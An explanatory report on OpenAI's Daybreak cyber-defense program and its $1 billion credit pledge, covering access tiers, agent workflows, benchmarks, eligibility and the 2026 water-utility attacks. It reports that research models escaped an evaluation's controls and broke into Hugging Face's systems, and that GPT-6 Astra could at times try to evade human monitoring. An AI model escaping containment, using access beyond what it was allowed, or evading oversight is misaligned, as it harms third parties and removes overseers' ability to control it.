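# OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders program: credits, training and support

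## What Daybreak is and which tools it includes

Daybreak is an OpenAI program that gives verified defenders AI models and tools for authorized security work. Defenders are people who protect computer systems, such as security staff in companies and public agencies, outside consultants, and maintainers of widely shared software. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026. On September 3, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it pledged $1 billion in subsidized access for organizations that protect essential services on small budgets. By that date, thousands of people were using Daybreak in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, including cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. The pledge subsidizes access to this existing program, so what a water utility or a county can do with the help depends largely on the models and tools Daybreak includes.

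A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Findings are reports of possible vulnerabilities produced by scanners and AI models, and many turn out to be mistaken, duplicated or harmless in context. Validation means checking whether a reported vulnerability is real and matters on the system in question. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Remediation means fixing the vulnerability and confirming that the fix works.

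OpenAI measures and prices a model's input and output in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. A model that reads a large program and reasons about it for hours uses tokens the whole time. A credit is a prepaid allowance that the holder can spend only on OpenAI's products. A county can therefore use credits to run scans, but not to hire someone to read the results.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Blue and Red

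Daybreak grew out of a problem with refusals. General-purpose models decline some security requests because the answers could help attackers, but these refusals also block legitimate work. OpenAI first responded in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme introduced with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Machine Herald (2026) described three levels of access. Ordinary users kept the model's general abilities while automated classifiers monitored for cyber-related activity. Users who passed an identity check gained features for professional defensive work, and vetted security specialists could join a further level by invitation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for its API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model.

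On April 16, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants. OpenAI wrote that advanced capabilities should be broadly available to defenders, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." The 17 companies listed included eight banks and investment firms, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA. The list included no utilities or local governments, though OpenAI gave some of the credits to specialists in open-source security. It also gave a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government evaluators in the United States and the United Kingdom so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

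The May launch combined this access scheme with Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code. eWeek reported in *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* that Daybreak offered three model configurations at the time: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber. Access looked limited, since organizations had to request a vulnerability scan or contact OpenAI's sales staff.

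OpenAI expanded the program in June, as Mascellino reported on June 23 in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (2026). The company released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose preview had mainly been a model that refused fewer requests, and updated the Codex Security plugin. It also opened a program for security vendors and started Patch the Planet, a project for open-source maintainers. OpenAI reasoned in its *Daybreak* post on the expansion that models now found vulnerabilities faster than defenders could patch them, so the tools also had to cover the later stages of the work.

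On August 10, OpenAI replaced Daybreak's earlier configurations with the current two access tiers. Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's general-purpose models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive work. OpenAI released a new specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the same day. Refusals were still the main complaint, and Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after safety tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities.

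OpenAI expanded Daybreak twice after the September pledge. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers. On November 12 it presented two products built on AI agents, which Le Monde Informatique described in *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). Daybreak Red Team automates penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system, and Daybreak Defense Factory speeds up the preparation of patches. Despite the similar name, Daybreak Red is an access tier rather than a product.

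### What each tier unlocks

In early September, the Blue tier ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Red tier on GPT-5.6-Cyber. The arrangement has since become more complicated. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of late November. "Fewer refusals" means that the model accepts more security requests than it would from an ordinary customer.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
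| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also holds Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All approved organizations |
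| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |

An organization with Blue alone can use the newest mainline models if its account includes them, but they refuse the same requests from it as from any other customer. The looser refusal behavior applies to somewhat older models. OpenAI has said it wants to extend this behavior to Astra, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that the company was widening early tests of Astra through Blue.

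OpenAI recommends the Blue tier as the starting point for most security teams. It covers code review, malware analysis, incident response, sorting vulnerability reports by urgency, and checking that patches work. The Red tier adds penetration testing, exploit development for validation, and controlled vulnerability research, all on systems the organization has permission to test. Organizations need neither tier to find and patch flaws in their own code, because OpenAI's models can do this under standard safeguards.

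The tiers differ widely in how often their models complete advanced security requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways around a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of an internal OpenAI test. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of these requests, and the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. These percentages measure willingness and are little evidence of skill. Blue removes obstacles to everyday defense but leaves refusals of attack-like work almost unchanged, so it is not a lighter version of Red. Blue is probably enough for a county that wants its own code reviewed.

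### How OpenAI controls access

An organization applies by filling in a form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organization's contact to start a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI reviews eligibility and suitability itself. Its decision specifies the tier, models, users and workspace. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

Even after approval, Daybreak's controls are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and people who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT also have to switch it on before making a request. Red requires single sign-on, a central login that the organization manages. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses approved in advance.

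Individuals can apply for Blue but generally not for Red. They must be at least 18, hold an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device used to verify who is logging in. OpenAI announced that the key requirement would take effect on September 1, and later gave existing users until October 1 to meet it.

Approved users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to assess. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or use it on behalf of outside customers; security vendors that want to do so go through a separate partner program. OpenAI monitors use and requires legal attestations. Approval does not include Zero Data Retention, a separate arrangement about what customer data OpenAI keeps. A public body that handles residents' records would need to settle this before its first scan.

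Some of the safeguards concern the AI agents themselves, which are models that can run commands, read files and change code. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes how, in July 2026, research models escaped the controls of an evaluation and used exposed credentials and a series of linked vulnerabilities to compromise parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. It also advises them to keep security agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to sensitive live systems or the open internet. Following this advice takes some technical skill, which is scarce at many of the organizations the pledge is for.

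### Codex, Codex Security and the Defense Factory

Most users reach Daybreak through Codex, which links the models to an organization's code, tests and other tools and lets people review the results. Codex Security adds security workflows. It first builds a threat model, which describes what the software does, what an attacker might want from it and where outsiders can reach it. It then looks for plausible vulnerabilities, checks whether an attacker could reach the affected code, gathers evidence, drafts a patch and tests it. It can also start from other scanners' findings. The organization's staff choose which findings to pursue and which changes to apply.

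Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, three months after its research preview began. OpenAI counted over 500,000 findings as fixed based on automatic checks. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 as fixed, which is the more reliable count.

OpenAI published the design for the Defense Factory in the week of the September pledge and turned it into a product in November. It is designed to run the tools continuously instead of in occasional audits. Agents use an organization's existing scanners, code repositories and ticket systems, and each run takes place in a fresh test environment that is discarded afterwards. A shared file, SECURITY.md, records findings about the system from earlier runs so that agents can focus later runs on changes and unresolved risks.

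OpenAI developed the design during an emergency review of its own systems, described in *The defender's window is closing*. More than 250 people took part, covering over 100 service areas. The results are the most detailed public evidence of how the cycle performs in practice, but OpenAI is far better equipped than most organizations.

### One flaw through the cycle

The work cycle has five steps: inventory, discovery, validation, assigning an owner, and verified remediation. To see how they fit together, suppose a county with Daybreak Blue runs a website where residents pay their water and property tax bills.

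**Inventory.** Agents compare hosting records, configuration files and staff lists to map what the county runs. They link the payment site to its source code and to the office responsible for it. They also find an old copy of the site that was left online after a redesign. At this stage, a person has to decide which systems the agents may access. If a contractor hosts the site, the county needs the contractor's explicit permission before testing starts.

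**Discovery.** The agents use the threat model to examine the code. They find that the site checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the requested bill belongs to that visitor. One resident could open another's bill and see their name, address and debt. If the scan had found nothing, that would not have shown that the site was safe. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that built a similar system, found that a single run catches only about half the bugs that repeated runs do.

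**Validation.** An agent tests the suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the site with two fictitious residents. It logs in as one and requests the other's bill. If the bill appears, the agent has reproduced the flaw and saves the evidence. OpenAI's design requires more proof than a reading of the code. The agent also checks for duplicates and finds that a resident reported the same problem by email in the spring. A staff member then approves the ticket and confirms its priority.

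OpenAI's figures suggest how much this step filters out. Its agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software. After validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Findings that the agents did not reproduce may still have been real, because setting up test environments held the work back and the team had to learn to tell a failed reproduction from a test that could not run properly. A county whose payment site depends on an outdated database and an outside card processor could have the same difficulty.

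**Assigning an owner.** The treasurer's office runs the payment service, the IT department hosts it and a contractor wrote the code. An agent can check the records and propose the contractor as the owner. Someone in the county has to confirm the choice, and someone at the contractor has to accept the job, because a person named on a ticket may not have read it. After OpenAI converted its service records into a form that agents could use, its staff accepted 90.6% of ownership assignments. People handled the unclear cases.

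**Verified remediation.** An agent drafts a patch that makes the site compare the bill's owner with the logged-in resident. It tests that residents can no longer open a neighbor's bill and can still pay their own. A person reviews the change, authorizes its release and picks the time, preferably avoiding the day tax bills are due. After release, the county has to test the live site again. In this case, that test shows that the old copy from the inventory still runs the unpatched code. County officials still have to decide whether to search the access logs for misuse and whether to notify residents.

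OpenAI had a similar problem. Agents wrote all the patches in its review, and staff later rolled back only 0.53% of them. But follow-up checks found a gap between the patches engineers had merged and the fixes running across the company's machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* page warns, below a chart of urgent findings marked as done, that a recorded completion does not prove a fix was deployed and independently verified. The same caution applies to any count of "fixed" vulnerabilities from the pledge.

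### What the models can do in tests

OpenAI supports its case for Daybreak with tests of long tasks, tests of single skills, and work on real software. The best-known long task is "The Last Ones," a 32-step simulation. According to the August version of OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Unlike questions about isolated facts, such a test indicates whether a model can keep a long operation on course. But ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally able, a gap this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 7% of the time.

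CyberGym and ExploitGym each test a single skill. CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on it and the mainline GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. ExploitGym is more demanding because the agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on it in June, and GPT-5.5 scored about 26%. Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in November, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These later scores aren't comparable with the June ones because OpenAI had moved to a new in-house version of ExploitGym by August. OpenAI reported that month that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat its predecessor, despite the lower number.

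The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in an open-ended test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better in the standard version of a harder exploit test. This is fairly good news for a small organization, because a clear report is much of what it needs from the tool, and Sol is available with Blue.

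The results are more impressive on real software that human specialists had examined for years. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed the first. With GPT-6 Cyber, they found 81 unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao reports that 588 of them were previously unknown. A comparable study with GPT-5.6 Sol in July had produced 166.

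These results are also why OpenAI restricts the model. It rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking abilities as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, its internal scale for dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6 Cyber was rated High. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, it said one reason for broad access was that they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but it warned that this advantage might narrow. The jump in working exploits between July and November suggests the warning was right.

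It is uncertain how well these results would carry over to a small utility. Firefox, V8 and Linux are open-source projects, so the models could read all the code, and experienced maintainers were available to judge the reports and release fixes. A small water system probably runs commercial software without access to the source code, on equipment it cannot easily copy into a sandbox or restart for a test. The benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce a flaw, build an exploit or write a report. They do not measure how long a fix takes to reach a working pump station, or whether staff there can tell a good patch from a bad one. The six-week plan in OpenAI's playbook assigns separate jobs to an executive sponsor, a delivery lead, and security, application and platform teams, but at a small utility one or two people may have to fill all of those roles.

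## The $1 billion pledge: what it pays for and who can apply

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the pledge on September 3 to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The pledge covers subsidized access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI is "targeting" the access for use within six months, or by about March 3, 2027. The program starts in the United States as Daybreak for America, and OpenAI said it intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks. On September 23, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak.

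### What the pledge pays for

The $1 billion is credit on OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* pointed out. Recipients can use it to review old code, analyze suspicious activity, find and validate vulnerabilities, decide which ones matter most, and develop and test fixes, but not to buy equipment. For example, if a water utility learns of a flaw in a pump controller that the manufacturer no longer patches, credits could pay for a model to study the flaw and suggest how to isolate the controller from the rest of the network, but the utility would need other funds to replace it.

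OpenAI has not specified several terms that an applicant would need to plan a budget, including how much of the $1 billion goes to services. Its opening summary puts access, training, technical support and partnerships together under the $1 billion, but further down it commits $1 billion in subsidized access alone and presents the training and assistance as additional help. This leaves unclear whether a day of an OpenAI engineer's time would use up part of the $1 billion or be provided in addition to it. The Daybreak website advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits," which suggests that services are additional.

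The size of the discount is also unknown. Subsidized access can be free or merely cheaper, and the difference matters a great deal for the value of the pledge:

- If the credits are free and OpenAI values them at its normal prices, recipients get $1 billion of use and pay nothing.
- If OpenAI halves its prices and counts only the discount, recipients have to spend $1 billion of their own money before the whole subsidy is used.
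- If OpenAI halves its prices and counts the full value of what recipients use, they pay $500 million and the subsidy is worth $500 million.

The word "credits" suggests the first arrangement. But OpenAI called its earlier, much smaller offer to water utilities "no-cost," and it has not used that term for the pledge.

OpenAI has not published a minimum or maximum award, so applicants, from village water systems to large regional utilities, have little idea how much to request. It has also not said whether the subsidy covers Daybreak Red, the tier with specialized cyber models. A separate agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, hints that it may not. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the pledge, offers verified governments Daybreak Blue at half price but Red at the standard commercial price. OpenAI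 wrote that this agreement "builds upon" the pledge, but the pledge's terms could be different. Most small applicants will probably start with Blue anyway.

### Which organizations are eligible

OpenAI gives priority to US operators of essential services, starting its list of examples with water and wastewater systems and electric grid operators. "Alongside" them, it names state and local governments, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software, community and regional banks, and anyone else with "limited security resources." Water and power companies are evidently near the front, but a county can't tell whether it ranks behind them or level with them.

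The pledge is not aimed mainly at large companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* distinguishes it from the products that OpenAI's security partners sell to enterprises generally. But OpenAI has not defined "limited security resources" by revenue, staff numbers or customers served, so it is unclear whether a mid-sized electric company with a five-person security team would qualify.

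The table shows how the main groups figure in the announcement and what help OpenAI has offered them specifically.

| Group | Place in the announcement | Specific help |
|---|---|---|
| Water and wastewater systems | Among the first examples of priority groups | Earlier emergency offer; MS-ISAC pilot |
| Electric grid operators | Among the first examples of priority groups | Meetings for utilities |
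| State and local governments | Priority group | MS-ISAC pilot; separate half-price offer for Blue |
| Community and regional banks | Priority group | Meetings that include community banks |
| Nonprofits | Priority group | Nothing beyond the general offer |
| Open-source maintainers | Priority group | Patch the Planet |
| Hospitals and health systems | Mentioned, but not listed as a priority group | Planned work with health-sector defenders |

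OpenAI explicitly invites community banks to apply and includes them in a continuing series of meetings where it hears about defenders' work and helps them use its tools. It has not announced a banking pilot, a training course for bank staff or a set amount of credits for the sector. Many community banks rent their main banking software from outside suppliers. Such a bank could use credits to check its own website and network settings, but it would need the supplier's permission to test the system that holds customers' accounts.

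Hospitals' position is even less clear. OpenAI names health systems among the organizations it wants to help near the end of its announcement, but leaves them out of its list of priorities. A hospital could presumably apply as a critical infrastructure operator, and many US hospitals could also apply as nonprofits. Public hospitals are among the organizations MS-ISAC serves, and OpenAI says its pilot there could eventually benefit that wider group.

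Health-sector defenders will also work with OpenAI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Errol Weiss, chief security officer at the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), through which health organizations share information about threats, told the publication that subsidized access could bring essential security capabilities to the "last mile." No hospital had reported results when he spoke. Neither OpenAI nor Health-ISAC said how many hospitals would take part, when they would start or how much they would receive in credits.

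### How to apply

Organizations apply through a form on OpenAI's website, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, where they describe what they protect and how credits would help them find, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities. They also choose whether they need Daybreak access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026). The same article notes that OpenAI has not published detailed criteria for judging independent open-source projects.

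OpenAI warns applicants that submitting the form does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, partner services or any particular timeline. It also asks them not to include vulnerabilities, confidential information or sensitive security details. This is sensible, since a collection of unpatched flaws at water plants would be useful to an attacker, but it means applicants have to argue their case in general terms. A utility can write that it serves 8,000 people and runs 15-year-old control software, but it should not describe a vulnerability it has found.

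Getting the subsidy is separate from getting permission to use Daybreak's less restricted models. When deciding whether to grant permission, OpenAI considers factors including identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. A security researcher or an open-source project can argue that last point more easily than a utility that protects only its own customers, though OpenAI does not say how much that factor counts.

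A verified organization that doesn't receive credits can use Daybreak at its own expense. If an organization receives credits but isn't verified, it can't use either Daybreak tier. It could still check its own code with OpenAI's ordinary models, but OpenAI has not said whether Daybreak credits can pay for that.

OpenAI also has separate verification applications for individuals, enterprises and governments. Enterprises apply from inside the products. Any employee can start the application, but an enterprise administrator has to approve and submit it. A private water company that has never been an OpenAI customer would first need to set up an account and appoint an administrator. On September 10, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Blue. This probably helps a city's own water department, but a privately owned utility still has to go through the enterprise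 review.

### How far $1 billion would go

Spread evenly over six months, $1 billion comes to about $167 million a month. If OpenAI divided the whole sum equally among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces it had approved by September, each would get $500,000. If it instead divided the money equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get about $20,000.

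These amounts are easier to judge as tokens. OpenAI's prices vary by model and differ for input and output, so the table uses two illustrative averages, $5 and $20 per million tokens. The calculation is based on the assumption that the entire $1 billion goes to free credits.

| Recipients | Credit for each | Per month | Tokens at $5 per million | Tokens at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $500,000 | About $83,000 | 100 billion | 25 billion |
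| 20,000 | $50,000 | About $8,300 | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 50,000 | $20,000 | About $3,300 | 4 billion | 1 billion |

Even the smallest share pays for a lot of scanning at a small organization. For example, a model would need about a million tokens to read a billing website's 100,000 lines of code once, at about 10 tokens per line. A thorough review uses far more, because agents reread files, reason about them and run tests. If a review used 100 times as many tokens, it would cost $500 at the lower price and $2,000 at the higher one. A water system with $20,000 in credits could then run 10 to 40 such reviews in six months. Its staff probably wouldn't have time to deal with the results of that many reviews.

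This makes the six-month target look ambitious. If a typical participant used $5,000 of credit a month, OpenAI would need more than 33,000 participants, all active from the first day, to use up the $1 billion by March. That is over 16 times the number of organizations and workspaces it had approved by September. A few large users could make up much of the difference. A state government that scanned the software of all its agencies might use more credit in a week than a village water system uses in six months. But a shorter deadline gives OpenAI more reason to favor applicants that can use a lot of credit, and these are seldom the ones with the fewest resources.

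By December 5, just over half of the six months had passed, so at an even pace participants would have used about $514 million in credits. OpenAI has not published the amount of credits awarded or used, or the number of applications or approvals under the pledge. At the start of November, it was still advertising $1 billion in credits on its Daybreak website and inviting organizations to register their interest. This may mean that the program started slowly, or that the website had not been updated.

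The numbers that OpenAI has published do not show how many organizations have received credits under the pledge. The 2,000 organizations and workspaces were approved before the pledge. OpenAI also said that its second meeting for utilities, held in the week of the announcement, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half of the US population. As Help Net Security noted, that figure describes who came to a meeting.

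### The "defender's window"

OpenAI is moving quickly because of an argument Brockman made in *The Defender's Window* in mid-August. AI models can increasingly automate parts of real attacks, which makes old weaknesses, such as bugs buried in code and forgotten login permissions, easier to exploit. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix those weaknesses. They have a temporary advantage because OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. But other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and Brockman estimated that these models were only a few months behind the best in cyber abilities. He therefore argued that defenders should fix as much as they can before attackers have comparable tools.

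Brockman is more optimistic about what comes afterwards. OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write very secure code. Its models are also good at mathematical proofs, which could make it practical to prove that a program has certain security properties instead of only testing for flaws. If both efforts succeed, AI might favor defenders in the long run, and the dangerous period would be the transition.

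As a demonstration, Brockman had ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product, check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then spent about an hour fixing them. The issues included a flaw that could have let attackers forge emails from his domain, and unencrypted traffic between some of the companies hosting the site. The conditions were favorable because the site was small and simple, Brockman could approve every change, and a mistake would not have cut off anyone's water supply. The model was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least some of the benefit does not depend on special access.

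Wider access has some support outside OpenAI. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that blocking capable models also blocks security research and so helps attackers. His example is Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and was probably excluded from the special access that some US companies have. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* is more sarcastic about Brockman's essay but concedes that he might be right about AI attackers outpacing human defenders.

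Schneier also argues that if models keep improving, newer models will attack software that older models wrote. Defenders would then need the best models continually, not just for six months, and a single round of fixes in the winter of 2026 would not be enough. The window argument is strongest for the backlog of old flaws, because an organization that reduces it once can benefit for years. It explains less well how small organizations will stay secure after that.

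The argument also depends on how quickly defenders can apply fixes. A model might find a flaw in an afternoon, but a utility may have to wait for its supplier to issue a patch and then for a quiet period to install it. If that takes longer than the few months that open-weight models lag behind, the flaw will still be unpatched when they catch up. Finding it early may still help, because the utility can disconnect the vulnerable system or watch it more closely in the meantime.

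### The August 27 letter

On August 27, a week before the pledge, OpenAI began campaigning publicly for this argument by leading an open letter from technology, security and financial companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories besides the best-known names, and the total soon rose above 150. The signatories included OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Google, as well as Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE also listed the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, which became OpenAI's partner in the pilot a week later.

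OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* has separate requests for four groups. The signatories want leaders of every organization to treat cyber defense as an immediate priority. They ask security companies to make AI-based defense usable for critical infrastructure operators, and governments to pay for the defense of essential services that lack staff or money. They ask the leading AI companies for responsible access to models, "significant funding," training and hands-on support.

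The last request closely matches what OpenAI announced on September 3. OpenAI had already promised part of this when the letter came out. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported that the company's own commitments included subsidized Daybreak access for public-sector organizations, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators. The September pledge added the $1 billion figure and a target date.

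This makes OpenAI's commitment more specific than the letter, which has no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts. TechInformed also observed that some signatories used the appeal to point to products they already sold. The password-management company 1Password, for example, highlighted its integrations with several AI tools.

The letter's signatories recommend cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems, which would help organizations that receive credits make a fixed allowance last longer. They also want security companies to measure progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. OpenAI's published target for the pledge is instead based on how quickly participants use their access, so participants could meet it by running a very large number of scans without fixing much.

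### Disputes over motive, value and dependence

The pledge came at a delicate time for OpenAI. In July, its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the pledge, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that it rates as Critical for cyber capability. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, noted that OpenAI said Astra could at times try to evade human monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

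In July, some observers were already wondering whether OpenAI had staged the Hugging Face incident to show off its models (Fortune, 2026). Fortune found no evidence for this, and news reports suggested that OpenAI's own safety teams were alarmed. But OpenAI ended its post about the incident by encouraging defenders to apply for trusted access to its models. In August, Brockman wrote that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* noted that in late July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed such risks, but cautioned that the timing did not prove a connection. It also credited Brockman with publishing useful security advice for free.

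The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* makes the most detailed criticism of the pledge itself. It argues that a public display of safeguards is useful to a company preparing for a stock market listing, and that OpenAI's warning about more capable models is partly a warning about its own industry. OpenAI in effect replies that other developers are only months behind, so attackers would get these abilities even if it held back. That reply is weaker the more OpenAI's own releases speed up the rest of the industry, and neither side has shown how much they do. A commercial motive would not make the credits less useful to a county, but it would matter more once the county had come to rely on them.

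The Next Web objects that OpenAI has not said what discount the $1 billion represents and has given no list price to compare it with. OpenAI does have standard commercial prices, which it used as the reference point for its government discount, but it has not disclosed whether it values the pledge at those prices. If it does, the pledge will probably cost OpenAI well under $1 billion, since the price of a token normally includes a margin over the cost of producing it. Recipients would still get the full benefit of work they would otherwise have paid for, but for those that would never have bought Daybreak, the benefit depends on what they fix with it.

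The article's other main objection is that the subsidy puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. The uses OpenAI lists mostly involve reading code, settings and activity records, so the objection should not be taken to mean that a model will open valves or move deposits. The concern about dependence is still reasonable, because a small team that builds its routines around one company's tools, and gives that company's models a detailed map of its systems, will find it hard to change suppliers. Brockman advised defenders to consider competing products and wrote that the specific tool mattered less than getting capable AI to them, but the credits work only with OpenAI's products.

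The Next Web also doubts that access is what these organizations lack most, because many have nobody to read a scanner's output. Axios similarly noted the need for workers who understand how to protect physical systems. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and is offering training and technical support in response. It is hard to say whether these will be enough without knowing how much of each OpenAI will provide.

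### When the credits run out

OpenAI has not announced what recipients will pay after they use up their credits or after the six months end. Without further payment, an organization would still have its patches and the skills its staff have learned. It could also keep its inventory of systems and its record of past findings, and perhaps use them with another company's tools. But the regular scanning that the Defense Factory design depends on would stop.

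Governments have the clearest prospects because they get half-price access to Blue from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. OpenAI has published no comparable offer for nonprofits, private utilities, community banks or private hospitals.

The difference could matter a lot to an organization with a small budget. A water system that used $20,000 of free credits over six months would be using Daybreak at a rate of $40,000 a year. If the system is city-owned and qualifies for the government discount, the same usage would then cost $20,000 a year. A private operator would pay the full $40,000 unless it scanned less often or switched to cheaper models.

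## Water and electric utilities: emergency help and its limits

The pledge followed a summer of attacks on US water utilities. In July 2026, hackers tampered with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and some communities lost water pressure or received boil-water notices. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in help, which is the closest the pledge has come to a trial run in this sector. Utilities are a demanding test for any AI program because much of their equipment is old, depends on outside suppliers and can't stop for repairs.

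### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

The first official accounts came on July 30. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. Operators lost the ability to monitor their equipment and in some cases to control it. The incidents caused flooding and a loss of pressure, which endangers health because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), reported the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, and warned that the attackers were targeting water organizations of all sizes.

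The damage at each utility depended partly on what the controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Losing a controller that runs the main pumps is much worse than losing one that only reports a tank's level, which a utility can manage without for a while. ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reported that the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, went offline temporarily. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment as of August 4. Cybersecurity Dive later reported several temporary shutoffs.

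News reports give very different figures for the scale of the attacks, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 states | FBI and EPA, July 30 | States where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI since July 27 |
| At least 12 states | Unnamed sources who spoke to news organizations, early August | States with reported or possible intrusions |
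| More than 30 | News reports, July 31 | Community water systems attacked in Minnesota |
| More than 100 | CISA, August 21 | Internet-exposed systems targeted during July |

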